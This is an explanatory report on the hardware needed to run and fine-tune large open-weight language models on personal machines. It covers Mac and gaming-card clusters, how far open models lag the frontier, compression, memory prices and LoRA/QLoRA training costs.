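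The total of 518 GB would just fit in a 512 GB Mac Studio, which has about 550 GB in decimal units, but the actual files are larger. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) ran the Kimi K2 Thinking version, which took up more than 600 GB, or about 4.8 bits per parameter. The next table therefore uses 620 GB, including the cache. It excludes a tenth of each machine's memory for the operating system and other programs, except on the AMD desktop, where it lists the 160 GB available to the graphics unit.

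| Machine | Number needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | 2 | $44,598 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 6 | $41,970 |
| Mac Studio, 256 GB | 3 | $32,397 |
| AMD desktop, 192 GB | 4 | $29,596 |

A much cheaper setup is available to people who can wait longer. Borecraft's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks used to run 1-trillion-parameter* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5, a later version, running at roughly 4 tokens per second on one computer with a single graphics card and 768 GB of Optane, a type of server memory Intel has discontinued. At that speed, writing the 20,000 tokens of the 40-turn task would take about 83 minutes.

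### Splitting a model across machines

In pipeline splitting, each machine holds some of the layers. With four machines and 61 layers, the first machine runs each token through its 15 or so layers and sends the result to the second, which continues from there. The result is a list of 7,168 numbers in Kimi K2, or about 14 KB, so even a slow network can carry it. But while one machine works on a token, the other three wait. For a single user, the cluster has the memory of four machines and about the speed of one. (Several agents can keep all four busy, because each machine can work on a different agent's token.)

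Tensor splitting instead gives each machine a quarter of every layer's weights, and all four machines read their quarters at the same time. Each machine computes only part of the layer's result, so they have to exchange and add up their parts before continuing. This usually happens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the experts, which makes 122 exchanges per token.

The amount of data is still small, so the delay before each message arrives matters more than the capacity of the cable. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one Mac read another's memory over a Thunderbolt 5 cable without going through the usual network software. Geerling reports that this cuts the delay from 300 microseconds to less than 50. Home Ethernet uses the usual software, so 300 microseconds is a reasonable guess for its delay.

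Suppose the four machines are M3 Ultra Macs with a bandwidth of about 800 GB/s. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, or about 19 GB at 4.8 bits. One Mac would need 24 milliseconds to read that much, and four Macs reading a quarter each would need 6. Over 2.5-gigabit Ethernet, 122 exchanges take 42 milliseconds, counting both the delay and the time to send 14 KB. Over Thunderbolt with RDMA they take about 6. This gives the following ceilings, in tokens per second:

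| Connection | Pipeline splitting | Tensor splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-gigabit Ethernet | 39 | 21 |
| Thunderbolt 5 with RDMA | 41 | 81 |

So over home Ethernet, tensor splitting would be slower than keeping each layer whole, but over the faster link it would be nearly twice as fast. The cheap AMD desktops would do worse in either case, because their lower bandwidth limits them to 14 tokens per second even with pipeline splitting.

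A cluster can also divide the work by phase. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes a test by EXO Labs, which makes the clustering program exo. A DGX Spark, which computes faster, processed the prompt, and a Mac Studio, which has more bandwidth, generated the answer. With a small model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the pair was 2.8 times as fast. An agent that reuses its cache would gain less, since it spends most of its time generating output.

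### Measured speeds on linked Macs

Geerling tested four M3 Ultra Macs with 1.5 TB of memory in total, on loan from Apple. He compared exo, which supports RDMA, with llama.cpp, which gives each machine some of the layers. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* lists the results in tokens per second:

| Model and program | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
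| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters), exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion), exo | does not fit | 21.6 | 28.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion), llama.cpp | does not fit | 18.5 | – |

A trillion-parameter model can therefore run on a desk fast enough for an agent. At 28.3 tokens per second, writing 20,000 tokens takes 12 minutes. But four Macs ran DeepSeek only 1.5 times as fast as one. The time per token fell from 47 to 31 milliseconds, while a perfect four-way split would have cut it to 12. The other 19 milliseconds is about 155 microseconds for each of the 122 exchanges DeepSeek makes per token. That is three times the delay of a single message, possibly because an exchange among four machines can take several messages in a row.

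The penalty for a slow link is larger in practice too. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports 25 tokens per second for Kimi K2 with RDMA and 5 over a standard connection. Apple claims that four of the newer M5 Ultra machines are up to three times as fast as one. That is twice the gain Geerling measured, but Apple probably picked a favourable model, since it says "up to".

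These clusters were also awkward to run. Geerling was using prerelease software, and although exo performed well when it worked, he often had to restart all four machines. There are no switches for Thunderbolt 5, so every Mac needs a cable to every other Mac, which limited the cluster to four. An agent working unattended overnight needs a more stable system, though a year of updates may have made these clusters stable enough.

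### The claim of 90% from twelve gaming cards

Clusters of gaming cards are the other common approach. A user called mrguo6221 posted on Qwen's model page that Qwen3.6-27B had scored 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using twelve RTX 4090 cards, each modified to have 48 GB of memory instead of 24. The score is self-reported, and the user considers it competitive with the best closed models.

The twelve cards ran three copies of the same 8-bit model, four cards to a copy, which let the user finish the benchmark sooner but had little to do with the score. Most of the gain came from the harness. The model solved 67.8% of the problems with a simple harness and 88.0% on the first attempt with Claude Code, which connected to it through a translation program of about 47,000 lines. The last 2 points, or 10 problems, came from repeating runs that had crashed and from retesting four problems against a live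 website.

To show that the harness was not tailored to the benchmark, the user replaced Claude Code with Qwen's own agent program and still scored 85.4% without retries. But both runs used the same translation program, whose code is secret, and that program could be tailored to the benchmark.

The benchmark is also a problem. OpenAI's audit found roughly 82 seriously flawed problems, so a model that solves 440 of the 500 must have passed at least about 22 flawed ones, which is easier if it saw the original fixes in training. The post is decent evidence that a good harness improves a small model's performance a lot, but poor evidence that this model matches the best closed ones.

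### Where a cluster stops being a personal machine

Cost is the first limit. Geerling's four Macs cost just under $40,000 in December 2025. Two M5 Ultra machines with 512 GB and two with 256 GB would now cost about $66,000, with less storage. TWiT's *Is the M5 Ultra Mac Studio Worth It for Local AI?* (2026) puts high-end cloud subscriptions at $200 to $500 a month, so one 512 GB Mac costs as much as nearly four years of the most expensive subscription. Few individuals will ever buy the desktop described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online*.

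The Macs are quiet enough and use little enough power to run in a home. Each of Geerling's drew less than 250 watts and was almost silent, so four of them use no more electricity than a small space heater. Twelve RTX 4090 cards at their rated 450 watts would draw 5.4 kilowatts, the full capacity of three ordinary American household circuits, and their fans would be too loud to sit beside comfortably.

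One or two large-memory desktops are still personal machines. Four are a borderline case, mainly because of the price, and the twelve cards are closer to a small server room. Proposed treaties that limit cluster size may be harder to enforce against the four desktops than against the twelve cards, because a neighbour or an electricity company could notice the cards but probably not four quiet Macs.

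## How far and how fast the hardware floor has fallen

In December 2025, Geerling needed at least two linked Macs to run Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model that takes up more than 600 GB. Two months later, Qwen released a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters that takes up about 20 GB and fits on one gaming graphics card. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall measure of model ability, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.6 and the hosted version of the Qwen model scores 144.9, both with margins of error of several points.

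The hardware floor is the least hardware that can run a model of a given capability at a usable speed. One way to measure its fall is to hold the machine fixed and count how many months the models it can run lag behind the best models in data centres. Another is to hold a benchmark score fixed and track the size of the smallest model that reaches it. The two measures can give different impressions. If the best closed models improved twice as fast and small models kept pace, the lag in months would stay the same even though the floor was falling much faster.

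### The lag on a single gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one top gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It assumed 4-bit weights and set aside 6.6 GiB for a cache of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead, which limited models to 28 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090. It then fitted one straight line through the scores of the best open models under the limit and another through the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

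Small models lagged the frontier by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, and 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The lag was 12.4 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though small models were improving faster than the frontier on that benchmark.

One model from Epoch AI's data shows where such numbers come from. Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 came out in late July 2025 and scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o3-mini had passed that score six months earlier. The Qwen model also scored 71% on GPQA-Diamond, a score OpenAI's o1 had beaten almost eight months earlier.

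Part of the progress in this estimate came from a new graphics card, because the size limit rose by more than 40% when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag longer than estimated. But the estimate leaves out models that sit partly in ordinary memory and compression below 4 bits, and including them would probably shorten the lag a little.

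A cache of 8,000 tokens is also far too small for most agents. But newer model designs need much less memory per token, so 6.6 GiB on the same card would hold about 216,000 tokens of Qwen3.8-27B's history at 8 bits, enough for a long agent task.

The estimate is now more than a year old, and in late November 2026 Epoch AI's list of its work on open models had no newer one for gaming cards. The ECI allows a rough update. According to Epoch AI's record of the frontier, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the score of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, in April 2025. The Qwen model followed in February 2026, just over ten months later. The margin of error on its score runs from 141 to 151 points, so the lag could be anywhere from less than 7 months to about 14. So the old range still looks about right, at least for early 2026.

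For agent work, the closest comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months earlier. Claude was still about 5 points ahead on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo-Bench, so the lag on those tests was more than six months. But the lag was probably shorter for operating a desktop computer, where Qwen reports 84.3% for its own model and 72.7% for Claude.

### Open models of any size

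The lag is shorter when model size isn't limited. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and, as mentioned earlier, at four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. The gap in May was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a newer figure, from December 3. Raschka measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index that stays comparable over time. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

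| Estimate | Open models included | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Those that fit on one top gaming card | Four different measures | 6.3 to 12.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Any size | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Any size | ECI | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Any size | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Any size | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
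| Raschka, December 2026 | Any size | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

How far open-weight models lag depends on the subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the top open model. Someone worried about hacking should use that paper's longer figure of six to seven months, though that is still not long.

Raschka's method tends to give short lags because the frontier moves in jumps, and an open model that scores between two closed models counts as level with the later, better one. Measuring the gap in points can give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months rather than four. The frontier may have moved unusually fast in early 2026, or the four-month estimate may slightly understate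 how far open models lag.

An open model can also lag by only a few months and still score well below the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. All of these comparisons use public models, and the companies may have had better ones in private.

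The lag also doesn't show whether a model is useful. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, which is not a huge difference. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but when the frontier moves fast, open models can go from interesting to useful even if their lag barely changes.

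### The size needed for a fixed score

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measures the floor the other way, by holding the score fixed. Puri, a researcher at RAND, used results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Each model's score is its average on six tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The size needed is then:

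size needed on a date = 25th percentile of the sizes of models that beat the chosen score by that date

For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. Puri found a similar pattern on each of the six tests separately. The sizes are for 16-bit versions, so quantization can reduce them further.

Puri's paper came out in January 2026, but its "past year" probably ended around February 2025, when the leaderboard closed, according to Epoch AI. Using the 25th percentile could also exaggerate the fall. If a thousand people upload slightly different versions of one small model, the percentile drops even though the smallest capable model hasn't changed. Puri acknowledges that developers may also have fitted models to these tests.

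Epoch AI's data offer a partial check. In January 2025, a 33-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, 74% on MMLU-Pro and 41 on the Intelligence Index. Four months later, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer R1 scored almost the same (61%, 74% and 42) with about a quarter as many parameters.

The same is true of larger models. A Qwen model from July 2025 has 235 billion parameters and an ECI score of 145.8, about one point above the 35-billion-parameter model that followed seven months later. In both pairs, the parameter count fell at a rate of more than tenfold a year. These pairs are hand-picked, though, and a typical pair would show a slower decline.

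Puri's six tests don't show that an agent needs only a tenth of the hardware it needed a year ago, because none of them involves an agent. They score a model's answers to questions, which is weak evidence of whether it can work through fifty tool calls. Nixon and colleagues' smallest model, for example, could write code but failed every task as an agent.

### The same size, four months apart

For agents, the better evidence comes from comparing two models of the same size. Qwen released Qwen3.6-27B on April 22, 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B on August 14. They need about the same amount of memory and do about the same amount of arithmetic per token. The table shows some of Qwen's own results for both, in percent.

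| Test | Type of task | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short coding problems | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| HLE | Very hard questions in many subjects | 24.0 | 30.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 63.4 | 73.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 63.9 | 84.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Difficult agent tasks, first attempt | 10.6 | 20.4 |
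| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long programming tasks | 13.3 | 42.2 |

The two models score almost the same on GPQA-Diamond, but the newer one solves three times as much on DeepSWE. A chart like Puri's would have shown very little progress over those four months if it relied on tests like GPQA-Diamond. That is partly because GPQA-Diamond has little room left for improvement. But HLE has plenty of room, and the score there still rose by less than a third.

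Long tasks also magnify small gains in accuracy per step. If an agent cannot recover from mistakes, raising its accuracy per step from about 96.0% to 98.3% increases its success rate on 50-step tasks from 13.3% to 42.2%. A small improvement at each step can therefore make a model useful for work it mostly failed at before.

Qwen ran these tests itself, and the jump may partly reflect training on similar tasks. But even PrismML's lower DeepSWE score for the newer model, 30.1%, is more than double the older model's. Someone who bought a gaming card in April could run a much better agent on it in August by downloading the newer model.

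### A new model on a card from 2018

Old graphics cards benefit too. OpenNET's *Выпуск открытого движка инференса LLM TinyCoder 1.0.9* (2026) reports measurements by the developer of TinyCoder, a new open-source program for running models. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 gaming card with 11 GB of memory, Qwen3.8-27B reads 726 tokens per second and writes 29.8. That writing speed is higher than AMD's figure for a current laptop processor, which was up to 24.5 tokens per second.

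This works only at very low precision. OpenNET names the file format but not the number of bits, which was most likely between 2 and 3 in this test. A 4-bit file of 17 GB would leave at least 5 GB in the computer's ordinary memory, and reading that much for every token at 80 GB/s would limit the speed to about 15 tokens per second. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* lists 9 to 11 GB of memory for 2-bit versions of the model and 12 to 14 GB for 3-bit ones.

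It is hard to tell how much this reduces quality. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* is a 10.15 GB version that averages 2.47 bits per weight. Its makers compared it with an 8-bit version on commonsense reasoning, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench and found no measurable loss. But tests like these can miss damage to an agent, as they did with PrismML's September model.

Memory for the history is an even bigger problem. With a 10.15 GB file, an 11 GB card has about 1.7 GB left for everything else. An 8-bit cache using 1 GB of that would hold about 30,000 tokens, so the example agent from earlier would run out of room after ten steps. An old card can therefore run the model quite well as a chatbot but only for short agent tasks. PrismML's 5.9 GB version would leave much more room, though this would help only if its agent scores hold up.

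### Where the fall came from

Epoch AI gives three reasons why models that run on gaming cards keep up with the frontier: open developers have scaled up training about as fast as closed ones, distillation works well, and graphics cards have improved. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes, but the available comparisons allow a rough ranking.

Training seems to matter most. The two Qwen models have the same number of parameters, so neither compression nor better chips can explain the difference between them. Qwen describes the newer model as better at planning and at using feedback but doesn't explain what produced the gain. Some of it could come from distillation from Qwen's larger models.

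Epoch AI's data include a cleaner example of distillation. Qwen2.5-32B scored 26 on the Intelligence Index and 47% on GPQA-Diamond. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 41 and 62%. Generating each token takes the same hardware for both models, but the distilled model produces many more tokens because it writes out its reasoning. Dong and colleagues' tests of tool use showed that such gains do not always carry over to agents.

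Compression has made models much smaller, but most of that reduction can't be repeated. A typical 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B is about a third the size of the original, and PrismML's version is about a ninth. Even at exactly 1 bit per weight, the model would take up 3.4 GB, more than half the size of PrismML's version. Better methods can still reduce the loss of quality at a given size. In August 2026, for example, Unsloth claimed 10% more accuracy from a new version of its method.

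Better chips have contributed the least to lowering the hardware floor. The top gaming card had 11 GB of memory in 2018 and 32 GB in 2025, an increase of about 18% a year. TinyCoder runs at 81.8 tokens per second on the 2025 card, the RTX 5090, only 2.7 times as fast as on the 2018 card. Puri estimates that the model size required fell by a factor of ten in one year. If even half of that is real, better models have lowered the floor far more than better cards have.

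Software mainly affects speed. In *From 25 to 283 tok/s*, Ollman used speculative decoding and patches to the server program to raise the speed of Qwen3.6-27B on two RTX 3090 cards from 25 to 100 tokens per second. But newer software is not always faster. In preliminary measurements, TinyCoder is 26% faster than exllamav3, an established program, on the 2018 card but 38% slower on an RTX 3090.

### Fewer gigabytes, more dollars

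AI data centres have made memory scarce. Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026 that the market researcher IDC expects PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. According to IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. The minimum hardware can therefore become more expensive even if it needs less memory.

For example, the 4-bit version of Laguna S 2.1, the coding model from the previous section, needs a DGX Spark with 128 GB. At 2.47 bits per weight, like the compressed Qwen model above, the model would take up about 36 GB and fit on the 64 GB machine.

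| Version of Laguna S 2.1 | File size | DGX Spark needed | Price at the machine's launch | Price in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 70 GB | 128 GB | $3,999 | $6,995 |
| About 2.5-bit (estimate) | 36 GB | 64 GB | not yet sold | $4,999 |

A buyer who accepts the heavier compression needs half as much memory, but pays $1,000 more than the larger machine cost at launch and risks lower quality.

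A given ability is not necessarily getting more expensive, even though the price of the 128 GB machine rose by 75%. If the model size needed for a fixed score fell tenfold a year and prices were proportional to memory, three months of progress would offset that increase. In practice it would take longer, because the 64 GB machine costs 71% as much as the 128 GB one. The increase is hardest on people who always want the largest model a desktop can hold.

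Higher prices also don't affect the machines people already own. An RTX 2080 Ti bought in 2018 can run a better model each year at no extra cost. A fall in PC sales would slow the spread of new machines, including any with new controls built into their chips, while the models that old machines can run kept improving.

### Forecasts of the floor

Extrapolating a trend can give a badly wrong forecast. The lag between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended that trend to the date when the lag would reach zero, though Dborin did not take the date very seriously. Repeating the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. On December 3, by Raschka's count, the best open model was still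 93 days behind.

Osman has forecast that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June, and Willison noted a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B in August. If the index didn't change between those months, the forecast came true by that measure within two months of GLM-5.2's score. But similar scores on that version of the index are poor evidence that the two models would do equally well on long tasks. A useful forecast would have to specify the tasks, the harness and the speed.

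A simpler guess is that the lag will stay about the same. If models that run on one gaming card remain 6 to 12 months behind the best public models, they would match the best of early December 2026 between June and December 2027. Matching them on long agent tasks would probably take longer, since small models are further behind on those. The guess also assumes that developers keep publishing the weights of their best small models, which they could stop doing at any time.

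## What fine-tuning on a personal machine takes

Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it as well as run it, but training takes far more memory than inference. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with the standard method would take the memory of about thirteen RTX 5090 cards. Two shortcuts reduce this to one card, and a modest training run then takes about a day. It is less clear how much such a run can improve an agent, because most of the published gains come from training on data-centre chips.

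### Why full fine-tuning doesn't fit

In full fine-tuning, the training program can change every parameter. It compares the model's predictions with an example text, then works backwards through the layers to find each parameter's gradient. A method called Adam decides how far to move the parameter, using running averages of its recent gradients and of their squares. For each parameter, the usual setup stores:

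- the parameter itself in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- a 32-bit copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't swallow small changes (4 bytes)
- Adam's two running averages in 32 bits each (8 bytes)

Full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 432 GB. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the 32-bit copy of the parameters and puts the minimum at 12 bytes per parameter, or 324 GB for this model. The full fine-tuning recipe in NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Qwen3.8-27B* uses eight graphics processors.

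Much of this data can sit in ordinary memory. Yuan and colleagues keep all of it there and send the model to the graphics card one layer at a time. They fully trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB RTX 3090, using 104 GB of ordinary memory. That is less than their own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, so the program presumably stores some of the data more compactly. At the same rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 200 GB, which few home computers have.

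### LoRA and QLoRA

LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's parameters are in matrices, each of which turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin ones:

new matrix = W + γ × B × A

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. The number of parameters to train is:

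LoRA parameters per matrix = r × (d_in + d_out)

Each feed-forward matrix in Qwen3.8-27B is 5,120 by 17,408, according to Qwen's model card, so it has 89 million parameters. With a rank of 16, LoRA instead trains 16 × (5,120 + 17,408) = 360,448 parameters, or 0.4% as many. Each of the model's 64 layers has three such matrices, for a total of 69 million trainable parameters, and the attention layers bring this to about 110 million. Even at 16 bytes each, the trainable parameters need only 1.8 GB of memory.

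The frozen weights must still be in memory because the program uses them to compute the model's output and pass the error back through the layers. QLoRA stores them in 4 bits each and trains the small matrices at higher precision.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 54 GB | 54 GB | about 18 GB |
| Added matrices | none | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Gradients, 32-bit copies and Adam's averages | 378 GB | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB |
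| Total before activations | 432 GB | about 56 GB | about 20 GB |

The 4-bit weights take 18 GB instead of 13.5 GB mainly because QLoRA programs usually leave the vocabulary tables at the model's input and output in 16 bits.

Training so few parameters reduces quality only slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. To do so, it needed a learning rate about ten times higher and had to be applied to all the layers. Adding LoRA only to the attention layers, as many people have done, gave worse results even with the same number of trained parameters.

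LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset holds more information than the added matrices can store. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks store about 2 bits per parameter and notes that text contains roughly 1 bit per token. The 110 million parameters in the example could store about 220 million bits, far more than the roughly 50 million bits in a dataset of 50 million tokens. But the supervised experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which may not match how well they work as agents.

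QLoRA's 4-bit weights can reduce quality a little further. In the reinforcement-learning tests in *QeRL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.0% on school maths problems with QLoRA and 88.1% with 16-bit LoRA, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored the same with both. *From Zero to Deployment*, on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, advises against QLoRA for Qwen3.5 because that model has a high quantization error. Qwen3.8 has the same architecture, but Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* recommends a 4-bit version for QLoRA.

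### Which cards can hold it

The rest of the card's memory goes to activations. To save space, training programs usually keep only the input to each layer and recompute everything else during the backward pass. For Qwen3.8-27B, the saved inputs take 5,120 × 64 × 2 = 655,360 bytes per token. Recomputing a layer takes perhaps another 0.35 MB of temporary space per token, for a total of about 1 MB per token.

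That is about thirty times what an 8-bit KV cache needs for the same token, so a card that can run an agent with a 200,000-token history cannot train it on a history nearly that long. The table gives rough limits, with 1.5 GB set aside for the training program (10 GB for everything else on the DGX Spark).

| Machine | Method | Longest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB card | QLoRA | does not fit |
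| 24 GB card | QLoRA | about 4,000 tokens |
| 32 GB card | QLoRA | about 13,000 tokens |
| 48 GB workstation card | QLoRA | about 30,000 tokens |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 16-bit LoRA | about 70,000 tokens |

These limits assume that the program calculates its predictions for a few tokens at a time. Otherwise the scores for all 248,320 vocabulary entries would take up another 1 MB per token. Unsloth can keep the input table in ordinary memory, which would leave room for about 2,500 more tokens on the card. A program can also move the saved layer inputs to ordinary memory, but this slows training somewhat.

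The available reports roughly agree with these estimates. Unsloth says QLoRA works with 24 GB, and MindStudio's *How to Fine-Tune Qwen3 27B Locally* describes a run that used about 19 GB. The rental company Yotta Labs (2026) considers a 24 GB card tight, suitable only for short examples, and a 48 GB card comfortable. Unsloth also says LoRA needs "more than 36 GB", but the 16-bit weights alone take 54 GB, so that figure can apply only if the weights are compressed or partly stored elsewhere.

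### A day of computing, or 770 years

Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter. LoRA with recomputation does roughly three times that much work: once to make predictions, once to recompute the activations and once to pass the error back. This gives:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Full fine-tuning would take about a third more, because it also needs a gradient for every original parameter.

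Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens takes 6 × 27 billion × 50 million, or about 8 × 10¹⁸, operations. An RTX 5090 running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, just under half its peak 16-bit rate, would finish in 22.5 hours and use about $2 of electricity. That rate is realistic, since *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) reports training a 14-billion-parameter model in 16 bits on the older RTX 4090 at 1,300 tokens per second, which is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by the same formula. QLoRA would probably be somewhat slower, because it also has to unpack the 4-bit weights.

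Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text. If Qwen3.8-27B learned from 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for such a model, pretraining took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The same card would need 770 years for that, even if it had enough memory. Someone who fine-tunes the model at home doesn't have to repeat this work, because the downloaded model is already pretrained.

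Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take more than a million such fine-tuning runs. Even the pretraining in the example uses about a quarter of the threshold.

People can pretrain much smaller models on gaming cards. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that four RTX 4090 cards could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a model comparable to Qwen2-1.5B on a cluster of RTX 5090 cards for less than $5,090. But models of this size are far too weak for most agent work.

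### Training runs on personal machines

Several machines can fully fine-tune smaller models. In the table, the RTX 3090 result comes from Yuan and colleagues and the others come from Schultheis and Alistarh, who used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work. The last column is calculated from the speed.

| Machine | Parameters | Tokens per second | Time for 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 7 billion | 1,400 | 10 hours |
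| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 7 billion | 2,400 | 6 hours |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 14 billion | 341 | 41 hours |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 14 billion | 2,000 | 7 hours |
| Four RTX 4090 cards | 32 billion | 3,400 | 4 hours |

The DGX Spark trains models faster than its slow decoding would suggest, because training speed depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. It trained the 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic at 1,700 tokens per second. At the same rate of operations, a LoRA run on Qwen3.8-27B with 50 million tokens would take about 32 hours. The Spark is probably better than a gaming card for training on long agent transcripts.

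Software support is still best for NVIDIA. When Unsloth published its Qwen3.8 guide, its desktop program could train only on NVIDIA hardware. Unsloth had announced support for Apple, AMD and Intel machines but had not yet released it.

The gains reported with these programs are mostly in maths, and some are smaller than they look. Schultheis and Alistarh raised Llama2-7B's score on school maths problems from 6.0% to 35.7%. Qwen2.5-14B went from 14.0% to 80.4%, but before fine-tuning it had scored 84.1% when the prompt included five solved examples. Training seems to have taught it mainly what kind of answer the test required.

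Yuan and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.6% to 92.5%, but they split a set of maths problems at random into training and test questions. The set contains many variations on the same original problems, so some test questions were probably close to ones the model had trained on.

Agents have also been trained on gaming cards, though the models were small. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) uses LoRA to train agents that operate graphical interfaces. Models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters each needed one RTX 4090, and those with 8 billion needed two.

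### Learning from another agent's transcripts

The simplest way to train a larger agent is supervised fine-tuning on transcripts, a form of distillation. A stronger model, the teacher, works through a set of tasks while the harness saves everything the teacher writes and its tools return. The student model normally learns to predict only what the teacher wrote, because an agent should learn to write commands, not to make up their output.

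The best-documented low-cost example is SERA, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes the full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, an older model. Fine-tuning raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 49.5% with a context of about 32,000 tokens, and the fine-tuned model scored 54.2% with twice that context. Generating the data and training the model took the equivalent of 40 days on one data-centre chip and cost about $2,000. The Decoder puts the cost at $400 to match earlier open-source results and $12,000 to come close to leading industry models.

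Much of the saving comes from the way Shen and colleagues produce transcripts, which needs no automated tests:

1. The teacher gets a random function from an existing program and a vague instruction to fix a certain type of bug connected with it. It makes some change to the program.
2. The teacher writes a description of that change, as a developer might when submitting it for review.
3. Starting again from the original program, the teacher tries to make the same change using only the description.
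4. A script counts how many lines of the first change also appear in the second.

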